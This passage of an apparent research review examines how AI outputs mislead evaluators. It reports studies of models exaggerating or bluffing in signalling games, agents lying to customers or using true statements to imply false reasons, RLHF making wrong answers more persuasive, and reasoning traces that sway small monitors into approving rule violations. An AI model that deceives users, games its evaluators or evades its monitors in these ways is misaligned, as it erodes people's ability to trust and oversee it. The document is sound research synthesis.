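| Best equilibrium | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Evaluator hears nothing | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |

An evaluator who subtracts the bias recovers the truth exactly, and one who believes the reported number loses only $b^2$. Both do better than they would in equilibrium, and so does the adviser. Fully strategic players would keep increasing the exaggeration, but the models added the bias only once, which is the best an adviser can do against an evaluator who believes the report.

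It is also unclear whether "0.32" is a lie, because a number with no explanation could be either a false report of the true value or a suggestion of what score to give. An evaluator who knows how the model chooses its numbers learns the same thing in both cases.

### Whether the models could have been more strategic

In another condition, the prompt explained that the equilibrium consists of intervals and gave their number, but not their boundaries. The four models built to reason at length before answering could often state a correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four models without this kind of reasoning almost never stated one.

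A model could get this right by working out the boundaries or by recalling a well-known formula from its training data. As a partial check, the researchers also gave the models an impossible number of intervals, two more than the game allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash disregarded the number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so more than 2% of the time. GPT-5.5 tended to accept the false number and send labels such as "Interval 9", so its success with the correct hint may mean only that it can produce intervals for whatever number it receives.

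The models also had no good reason to use the strategy. The reader in this experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages, so it corrected for any consistent exaggeration. Against such a reader, an adviser with $b=0.12$ loses 0.0144 by revealing everything and 0.0496 by playing the equilibrium. The hint increased the adviser's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The results therefore don't show what the same models would do if being vague reduced their loss.

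An error in the analysis at first hid the models' ability to play the equilibrium. The original procedure took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the truth. This worked for bare numbers, but it treated "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on the same scale. At $b=0.01$, GPT-5.5 stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, yet the procedure scored it as using only two intervals, with an information value of 0.17. Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected this by decoding each type of message separately, which raised the value to 0.54. They also checked the stated intervals directly against the theory, without fitting. Human evaluators can also miss information in a message because they don't know how to extract it.

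### A delegation game with an agent that wants to be hired

Arghal and colleagues tested only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the two-round game of delegation introduced earlier. In each round, the agent learns whether it has an 85% or a 15% chance of completing a task, and reports its chance as high or low. If the user delegates, she pays the agent 0.10 whether or not it succeeds. A success is worth 1 to her, and doing the task herself is worth 0.50, so she should delegate only if success is at least 60% likely.

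Honest reporting is never an equilibrium in this game, because a trusting user would blame failures on bad luck and the agent could bluff without losing her trust. If the user expects bluffs, a failure can make her stop trusting the agent, which then loses the second fee. An agent that cares enough about that fee bluffs only some of the time, unless its reputation is good enough to survive a failure, in which case it bluffs on every hard task.

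The prompt gave gpt-oss-120b its true chance of success, the user's current beliefs about it and how much each round counted, and described the model as a "strategic" agent, whose reports need not match the truth. Across 4,000 calls, the model reported a high chance of success on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones.

Suppose easy and hard tasks are equally common and the user knows this. A high report raises the probability that the task is easy from 50% to 64%, which makes success just under 60% likely. She should therefore do the task herself whatever the agent reports, so the agent is useless to her. A low report is much more informative, since it makes the task 96% likely to be hard, but she would have done the task herself anyway.

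The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts. It bluffed on 72% of hard tasks in situations where the only equilibrium is to bluff on all of them. The researchers asked it to state the payoff it expected from each report, and when these payoffs differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time. But in situations where the user was certain to accept a high report, it estimated the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. This suggests that its remaining honesty came from underestimating the user's trust, and that a model that understood the user better might bluff more. The bluffing rate also depended on the prompt, ranging from 62% to 86% across four other versions.

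To estimate the harm, Arghal and colleagues compared these reports with those of an honest agent. When the user delegates an easy task, she gains 0.25 over doing it herself. When she believes a bluff, she loses 0.45, so one bluff cancels out almost two good delegations. On average across the beliefs they tested, a user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of the gains she would have had with an honest agent.

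A user who knows exactly how often the agent bluffs can avoid some of this loss, but 71% of it remains, or about 48 of the 68 percentage points. A high report on a hard task looks the same as a high report on an easy one, so a user who relies on the report alone has to accept both or refuse both, however sceptical she is. She might still tell them apart by testing the agent's work.

These percentages depend on strong assumptions. The researchers measured only the first round and assumed that a strategic agent always bluffs in the second, where about two thirds of the loss occurs. They also applied a high-ability agent's bluffing rates to low-ability agents, which bluffed 11 percentage points less often in a smaller test. On the other hand, the 68% figure came from the prompt that produced the least bluffing of those they tried, and the most harmful prompt raised the loss to 85%.

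### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that the delegation game allows only two messages. An adviser who adds 0.12 to every number still reports different numbers for different true values, so a reader can reverse the exaggeration. An agent that can only report "high" or "low" cannot exaggerate slightly, so to make a hard task sound better, it has to send the message meant for easy tasks.

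Allowing more messages does not solve the problem, however. Arghal and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-120b real multiple-choice maths questions and let it report any confidence from 0 to 1. They asked each question once on its own and once inside the game. The model's average confidence was only slightly higher in the game, at 0.86 compared with 0.82, but 56% of its reports there were exactly 1. Its average confidence was 0.29 higher for right answers than for wrong ones outside the game, but only 0.14 higher inside it. Answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it. Some of that decline occurred because the model answered less accurately in the game, and the researchers could not explain why it did.

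The incentives probably matter more than the number of messages. In the scoring game, an adviser whose work deserves 0.20 wants a score of 0.32, so claiming 1 would be a serious mistake if the evaluator believed it. In the delegation game, the agent wants the user to say yes even if the agent is likely to fail, so no claim is too high. An AI system that earns a reward whenever an evaluator accepts its answer has the same incentive as the agent in the delegation game.

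The reader's knowledge of the bias also differs. The statistical reader in the scoring game sees many messages from the same model at the same bias, so it can work out the correction. An evaluator who knew only that the bias was equally likely to be any of the study's five values could subtract their average, 0.05, and would still lose only about 0.002, because all five are small. The delegating user doesn't know whether her agent is honest, but learning exactly how it reports would recover only 29% of her loss. Knowing the bias helps an evaluator only to the extent that good and bad work still produce different reports.

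The studies tested no models in common, so differences between the models may explain some of the difference in results. Running the same models through both games would help settle this.

### Agents with other reasons to mislead

Models differ widely in how often they give false information when the prompt gives them a reason to lie but no instruction to do so. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 models as customer-service agents. Each model first answers a neutral question, to confirm that it knows the customer is owed something such as a refund. The model then talks to a simulated customer after being given a private business reason to deny the claim. On average, the models made false statements in about 24% of these conversations, compared with 69% when the prompt told them to deceive. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never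 lied for the business reason alone, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so more than half the time.

The customer's initial trust hardly changed how often the models lied, but lies to trusting customers succeeded far more often. Among the 11 models that lied most readily, about 18% of lies under the business incentive succeeded with a distrustful customer, compared with 58% with a trusting one. All the customers could look up the policy, but the trusting ones did so less often.

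An agent can also mislead others to keep someone's secret. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which AI agents divide up work for four employees. Two of the employees privately refuse to work with a colleague who has harassed them, but one of the two has to. Their agents have read this in private messages, and another agent keeps pressing them to explain their choice of task. The two agents being questioned can disclose the secret, refuse to explain, give in, or invent a different reason.

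Of 140 agents based on seven open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the colleague, and 107 of those misled the others. Only 41 of the 107 made a false claim. The other 66 used true statements to suggest a false reason, for example by presenting an employee's lack of preparation for a task as a chance to learn. An evaluator who checked each of those statements separately would find nothing false.

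Stricter instructions about confidentiality made the agents less honest. With no such instruction, 71% of agents disclosed the secret and 38% misled nobody. With the strictest instruction, only 1% disclosed it, but the share that misled nobody fell to 21%. In a test with 100 agents, adding an instruction never to lie did not reduce false claims. The number of agents that made false claims without first acknowledging the falsehood in their reasoning traces rose from 9 to 16. These results come from one scenario, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks, but they show that a developer can create a conflict with honesty by adding a reasonable rule.

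### Prompted interests and trained ones

All of these interests come from text the model reads, whereas the main worry about AI evaluation is interests acquired during training. Experiments with prompts can still show what a model is able to do and how much an evaluator can learn from a given pattern of reporting. If a system bluffs on 56% of hard tasks, the consequences for the user are the same whatever the cause. But the rate might be different if the interest came from training. The prompt told gpt-oss-120b to maximise its payoff and allowed it to misreport, so the 56% partly reflects how well the model follows instructions.

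Interests that a model is given in a prompt may also be easier to override. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) examines chatbots that favour sponsored products. A user's request of thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the effect in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. A habit acquired over long training might not disappear so easily.

An interest given in the prompt is also easier to see than one learned in training. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), models advise a company whose chief executive will receive a bonus if profits reach a target. The models can mention the bonus openly and treat it as a legitimate business reason, so a reader can at least discount the advice. A system that has gradually learned to write "I checked this" because evaluators reward the phrase may have no such motive to mention, which leaves the evaluator with no stated bias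 to correct for.

In the customer-service study, fine-tuning a few open-weight models to favour the company did not significantly increase their false claims under the business incentive, while fine-tuning them towards honesty reduced these claims. The training was small in scale, so the results are weak evidence of what months of reinforcement learning might do. When the researchers instead selected training examples by how well the deception worked, the models did not lie more often under the incentive, but their lies became more successful in conversations where they had no incentive to lie. Counting false claims would not detect this change.

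## Experiments with people who judge an answer from one explanation

The simplest way to measure how a report affects its reader is to show people an AI system's answer with one explanation and ask whether the answer is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, a preprint from May 2026, describes such an experiment, in which high-school graduates judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely have solved the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement on top of a $3 payment.

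The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the problem and the answer. A second also saw R1's full trace, and a third saw another model's short summary of the trace. For the fourth group, a different DeepSeek model wrote an explanation of why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. For the fifth, the same model wrote reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

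The paper gives each group's accuracy and its recall (here, the share of right answers accepted). Since half of the answers were right, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The share of wrong answers accepted is therefore 100% plus the recall, minus twice the accuracy. For the answer-only group, that is 100 + 60.9 − (2 × 53.8), or about 53%.

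| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The paper also reports the acceptance rates directly, and these differ from the table by a point or two. By those figures, participants accepted 54% of wrong answers whether they saw the answer alone or with the trace.

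### Whether the explanations informed or only persuaded

The researchers conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Purely persuasive traces would have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, but these raised it by 15 points for right answers and at most 2 points for wrong ones. People were also as accurate with the traces as with arguments for and against the answer, which the researchers regard as the only condition that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers' description fits one-sided explanations a little better, since these raised acceptance by 14 points for right answers and 5 points for wrong ones.

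They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the answer-only group, at 47%, compared with 42% with the trace, 44% with the one-sided explanation and 41% with the arguments for and against. These figures contradict their statement that traces and explanations increased false trust.

The sample is too small to settle the question. Each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If all the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trace's effect would run from about 2 to 28 points for right answers and from about −12 to 16 for wrong ones. The trace could therefore have the same effect on both. The share of wrong answers accepted was 6 points lower with the arguments for and against, but this difference could also be due to chance, with an interval from about −20 to 8. The real uncertainty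 is larger, because each person made eight judgements and half of the problems were the same for everyone.

Participants also said that 57% of the traces and 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the model reached its answer, although the model that wrote the one-sided explanations had not seen R1's reasoning. According to counts recovered from the published percentages, participants accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they found the trace helpful, and 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones when they found it unhelpful. So nearly all of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from traces they found unhelpful. But they rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

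*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a similar pattern among people who read chains of reasoning with deliberate flaws. They detected fewer errors when they agreed with the model more and trusted it more.

With arguments for and against, evaluators accepted 57% of answers overall, the same as with the answer alone, but they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. An example from the study suggests a possible reason. R1 had correctly evaluated an integral, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes a solver could make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, but did not show that R1 had made any of them. An evaluator who notices this has some reason to accept the answer. If objections to wrong answers tend to be more specific, evaluators can use that difference to judge answers, but the experiment did not test this. Studies of debate, in which a second model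 argues the other side, examine the idea more directly.

### Evaluators who know more

Before seeing the AI's answer to a problem, participants said whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve the problem given time, or could not solve it. The table shows how accurately they then judged the AI's answer.

| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
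| Answer only | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| Summary of the trace | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| One-sided explanation | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 62% | 64% | 57% |

Some explanations seem to have made people less accurate when they knew the answer and more accurate when they didn't, but the first column is based on very few judgements. The percentages imply 35 judgements in the answer-only group, 24 with the summary, and 11 to 13 in each of the other groups. The 64% for the trace is 7 correct judgements out of 11.

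These counts also change the main comparison. People in the answer-only group claimed to know the answer about three times as often as people in the trace group, probably by chance, and this raised their overall accuracy. Without the judgements where people claimed to know the answer, the answer-only group accepted 52% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, which is no better than guessing. The trace group accepted 74% and 53%, and the group with arguments for and against accepted 68% and 47%, a difference of 21 points in each group.

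When participants could not judge an answer unaided, seeing the trace helped them about as much as seeing arguments for and against the answer. The trace raised their accuracy from 47% to 60%, with a rough confidence interval of 3 to 24 points for the gain. This is an after-the-fact analysis of a small experiment, but it weakens the claim that traces are uninformative. It doesn't show that traces are safe to rely on, since these participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

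The split by familiarity mostly compares problems that the same kind of person found easier or harder. Comparing experts with novices is a different test, and the older evidence on it is mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with an AI system's help. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts.

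In a 2023 study, Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists and physicians from other specialties X-rays with diagnostic advice. Some of the advice came with marks on the image showing the relevant area. The non-radiologists benefited considerably from the marked advice when it came from an AI. But all of the advice was correct, so a physician who followed it blindly would have scored perfectly. The study shows that less expert readers can gain more from a good explanation, but it did not test whether they are also harmed more by a bad one.

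In the same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of bad AI advice on 457 hospital clinicians diagnosing patients in written cases. The clinicians' accuracy fell by about 11 points when an AI model made systematically biased predictions. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, the drop was about 9 points, which was not significantly smaller. The highlighting sometimes showed that the model was relying on irrelevant parts of the image, but the clinicians made little use of this. Judging whether a model is working properly requires skills beyond their extensive medical knowledge.

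### Where explanations helped

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this for language models with 308 American adults. Participants answered factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Before answering, they saw a response from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The response could include an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

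| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Averaged over responses with and without sources, explanations raised acceptance by 9 points for right answers and 7 points for wrong ones. Explanations therefore persuaded people almost regardless of whether the answer was right, which supports the conclusion about one-sided explanations better than the exam experiment does. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 4 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 8.

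The way the researchers produced the explanations may account for some of this. They told ChatGPT which answer to defend and asked it why that answer was correct. A fluent defence of a false statement about Brazil's population looks much like a defence of a true one, so a reader who doesn't know the figures has little basis for telling them apart. The traces in the exam experiment came from actual attempts to solve a problem, so those that reached a wrong answer may have shown more signs that something had gone wrong.

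Sources help because they give the reader information that the system did not write. In this experiment they were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when the answer was wrong, so anyone who opened them had a good chance of finding the mistake. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When people clicked on a source for a wrong answer, they avoided the mistake 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't click, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. A system that cites irrelevant or invented sources could also gain credibility with readers who never open them.

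Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the explanations for right answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Although a contradiction always meant a wrong answer in this set, participants still accepted these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions occurred naturally and affected only three questions, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

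The wording of an answer can also help people judge it if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read language models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. These readers seemed to rely on superficial cues such as length. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

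An informative explanation helps only if the reader notices what separates right answers from wrong ones and acts on it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the sources often contained the information a reader needed to spot a mistake, but people who did not click on the sources never saw it. Many readers either missed the contradictions or noticed them and still accepted the answer.

People cannot easily tell from their own sense of understanding whether an explanation is helping. Baer and colleagues had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs, using highlighted regions that supposedly showed what the AI relied on. The highlighting overlapped with the region the AI actually used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than with fully correct highlighting. Their ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when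 the highlighting was fully correct.

An explanation can also discourage people from looking at better evidence. Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked non-experts to judge factual claims and an AI system's verdicts on them, and let them easily inspect the underlying evidence. People used the evidence in every condition, but less often when they also had a written explanation. They turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. That is sensible if people can spot bad explanations, but it offers little protection against a wrong answer with a convincing explanation.

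### Checking an answer after reading it

Most of these experiments gave people a few minutes at most, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave participants much longer. They recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants first stated how likely they thought each option was. They then read an answer by GPT-4 with its argument, revised their estimates, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI help. The researchers told them that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always correct. Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

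The extra guidance didn't help. Participants who had it answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for those who didn't, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In the first of two waves of participants, the group with guidance did significantly worse. Experts later reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 39% of the suggestions in it likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

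GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. A participant who accepted every answer would therefore have scored slightly above the average for people who had done up to 16 hours of research. Recchia and colleagues call this strategy deference, and argue that any method for helping people evaluate AI systems should have to beat it.

Many earlier experiments set an easier standard. They used consultancy, in which one model argues to the evaluator for one answer, and made the model argue for the wrong answer half of the time. An evaluator who always deferred to the model would be right 50% of the time, so doing better took only a little skill. When the model argues for the answer it thinks is right, as GPT-4 did here, an evaluator who always defers is as accurate as the model, so a better model is harder to improve on.

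Participants were about as accurate as someone who accepts every answer, but their checking could still be useful. GPT-4 gave 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so accepting them all gives an accuracy of 75%. The participants' accuracy of 74% means that they rejected roughly one right answer for each wrong answer they caught. That exchange is worth making with the payoffs from the billing example, where accepting a wrong answer loses four times as much as accepting a right one earns. The value of checking therefore depends on how much each kind of mistake costs.

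More worryingly, participants on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their online research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant who mistakenly judged an answer correct had found nothing that specifically contradicted it, and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

An evaluator who looks for a mistake and finds none should become more confident in the answer, even though she will sometimes be wrong. Suppose she starts at 75%, and her research would expose half of all wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing, her confidence should rise to about 86%. If she exposes a wrong answer, it should fall sharply. Bayes' rule implies that if she correctly judges how likely she was to find each piece of evidence, the average logarithm of her odds that the answer is right cannot rise across all the wrong answers.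 In this experiment it did rise, so participants seem to have treated an unsuccessful search as stronger evidence than it was.

The participants' own research helped somewhat, since they moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. The researchers attribute the rise in confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who has just read an argument for one option knows what supporting evidence would look like, and can easily find some without discovering where the argument fails. Asking people to commit to a view before they read the answer is a possible remedy, but it was not enough here, as every participant had already given an estimate before reading it.

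In a smaller preliminary experiment, 192 people talked freely with GPT-3.5 about similar questions. They were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model, which was right 75% of the time. People who also read the model's arguments for both options reached 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's score. These arguments may have helped people avoid some mistakes, as they may have in the exam experiment, but people still did no better than if they had simply accepted the model's answers.

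People can outperform an AI system without evaluating its arguments. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model did better on difficult questions than either people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages for questions they got right and 5.6 for those they got wrong, and did best when they sent none. This pattern fits the explanation that people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't, though harder questions may simply have prompted longer conversations.

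This strategy can produce more right answers than the person or the model would alone. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers and would have to guess the rest, while the model is right 75% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers what she knows and defers to the model on the rest, she gets 80% right. But she accepts every wrong answer the model gives outside her own knowledge, and her advantage over the model shrinks as the model improves. The reanalysis found no such pattern in a second task, where people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read and prior knowledge didn't help. The strategy therefore explains only some of the original success.

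A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues also discuss, is consistent with these results. People and an AI system together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the system alone when the system was better. An evaluator who knows less than the system often cannot tell which of her disagreements with it are justified, so she can overrule as many right answers as wrong ones.

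### Training on human approval

None of the systems in these experiments had learned from the participants' verdicts. The conflict of interest described earlier can arise when a system is trained on evaluators' mistaken approvals. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

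The researchers studied two tasks. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. For the reading task, the researchers used one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they imitated the students' habits by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

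| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Evaluators' error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41% | 65% | 43% | 59% |
| Reading, general preferences | 47% | 70% | 41% | 48% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% | 31% | 46% |

Overall approval of the models' output rose by 6 to 14 points, but the output was hardly more accurate than before. In the first row, after training, evaluators were wrong 59% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

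The researchers' examples suggest why the evaluators did worse. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, sometimes defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. So training weakened the same cue that had exposed some wrong answers about South America. The programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's full set, while the version written before training passed 58%.

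When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports the idea that the other rewards caused the harm by reproducing the gaps in the evaluators' checking. But the study did not compare evaluators of different ability, so it cannot show how good an evaluator must be to avoid the effect. It also had no answer-only baseline in the reading task.

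Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later reviewed the training code and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the set-up unrealistic and very easy for the model to exploit. They fixed these bugs for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge that their own evidence is not comprehensive, but they doubt that the original experiments show much about whether standard training on annotators' ratings produces misleading models.

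Their criticism is mainly about what caused the models to write as they did. It does not directly challenge the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models than from the untrained ones. The study is therefore still useful evidence that a model's wrong answers can become more convincing without the model being right more often, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval has this effect.

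## Experiments with AI evaluators that read another model's reasoning

The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers spent about 20 minutes on each question. No developer could afford that for everything an AI system writes, so developers increasingly use other models as evaluators. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes automated monitoring of all external use of the model that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". Checking everything with an evaluator as large as the model being checked would add still more cost and delay, so developers commonly choose smaller, faster evaluators, as Howe and Carroll (2025) point out in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. These tend to be less capable than the models they judge, which puts them in a similar position to the manager with the billing program.

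A model can read another model's whole reasoning trace, which few people would have time to do. Developers hope that traces will reveal behaviour that the final answer doesn't, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that an evaluator can detect such behaviour by reading its trace.

### A small evaluator persuaded by a trace

Howe and Carroll tested whether a model's written reasoning can mislead a small evaluator. They trained copies of Meta's small Llama 3 8B Instruct model to favour particular kinds of answer, such as recommending the earlier of two payments, then gave each copy written principles that called for the opposite. As training went on, the copies broke these principles more often while claiming in their reasoning to follow them.

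The evaluator, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, judged each response twice, once from the principles and the answer alone and once with the reasoning trace as well. Howe and Carroll counted the violations that it caught without the trace but approved after reading it. This number rose over training in all five of their settings.

They repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable Google model. The traces misled it in only 0 to 2 of about 60 responses, however long the other model had trained. In one case, the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the other model recommended the immediate payoff. In its trace, it stretched a principle about helpfulness to justify this choice and played down the later reward by suggesting that it might not be needed in a year.

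Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, which means emphasising the points for a conclusion the reasoner already favours and playing down the points against it. It differs from unfaithful reasoning, in which the trace does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A buyer who loves a car may sincerely give too much weight to its colour and too little to its repair bills. A transcript of her thoughts would be faithful, but it could still convince a friend that the car was a good buy. An evaluator therefore can't safely rely on a trace's conclusion just because the trace is faithful.

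The count could have risen even if the traces became no more convincing, because the models broke the principles more often as training went on. If traces misled the evaluator on a constant 20% of the violations it could catch from the answer alone, the count would still double from 4 to 8 as those violations rose from 20 to 40. Howe and Carroll also do not report how often the evaluator caught a violation only after reading the trace, so their results don't show whether traces made the evaluator less accurate overall.

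The experiments were also small, using one 8-billion-parameter model and 58 to 62 test examples per setting, and each was run only once. The tasks did not require written reasoning, which may have made it easier for the models to write whatever justified their choice. But if the effect does occur in larger systems, sending doubtful cases to a more capable evaluator may not be enough to fix it because, as Howe and Carroll note, a small evaluator that finds the reasoning convincing is unlikely to pass the case on.

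*Gaming the Judge*, a January 2026 preprint, found that changing only the wording of a model's reasoning can alter an AI evaluator's verdict, and that an evaluator's good accuracy on ordinary cases does not predict resistance to this.

### How more information can lead to a worse verdict

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a version of Good's result for reasoning traces: an ideal evaluator never loses accuracy, on average, by reading one. Let $X$ be the task, $Z$ the trace, $O$ the output and $Y$ the property the evaluator wants to detect, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Let $\delta$ be the accuracy an ideal evaluator gains by seeing the trace as well as the task, when it does not see the output. Then

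$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}.$$

Here $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the mutual information between the trace and the property, given the task. It measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who already knows the task. If it is 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits), the trace can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

A trace can reveal a lot about the output without helping the evaluator. When the property depends only on the task and the output,

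$$I(Y;Z\mid X)=I(O;Z\mid X)-I(O;Z\mid X,Y).$$

The first term on the right is all the information the trace gives about the output, and the second is the part of that information that does not concern the property. For example, a trace might show which sorting method a program will use but not whether it will contain answers copied from its tests.

Real evaluators fall short of the ideal in two ways. They may misinterpret the trace and so expect the wrong output, or they may misjudge the output even when they know what it is. Anwar and colleagues call the first error the information gap and the second elicitation error. If $\epsilon$ is the sum of the two errors in nats, the evaluator's accuracy differs from the ideal by at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. So an evaluator would do better without the trace if reading it adds more error than information.

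Misjudgement seems the more likely problem in Howe and Carroll's experiment. The evaluator and the models it judged started as the same model, so it should have had little trouble understanding their traces. It had also seen the answer, which contained everything it needed, because whether a recommendation breaks a principle depends only on the recommendation. The trace would not have helped an ideal evaluator, but it could persuade a fallible one to abandon a correct verdict.

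### When the trace contains something the answer leaves out

Traces are more useful for detecting influences that the answer does not reveal. If a model follows a misleading hint in a question, its answer may look like an ordinary mistake to someone who reads nothing else. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied such cases in open-weight models and found that an evaluator that read only the answer missed 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. The answer almost never acknowledged a hint that the trace left out. But in 11.8% of the cases where the hint had influenced the model, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged it.

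Traces may be more reliable when a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tests this by editing the steps in a model's trace and checking whether the answer changes to match. On problems with too many steps for the models to work out internally, larger models followed the edits more consistently, at least up to 14 billion parameters. On easier problems, a larger model may give the right answer whatever its trace contains, so the trace can be poor evidence of how the model reached that answer.

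Even a reasoning trace that the model needs can leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), models needed their written reasoning to diagnose difficult medical cases. The patient's sex strongly influenced their answers, but the traces almost never mentioned this influence. Such a trace might help an evaluator check the medical reasoning without revealing the bias.

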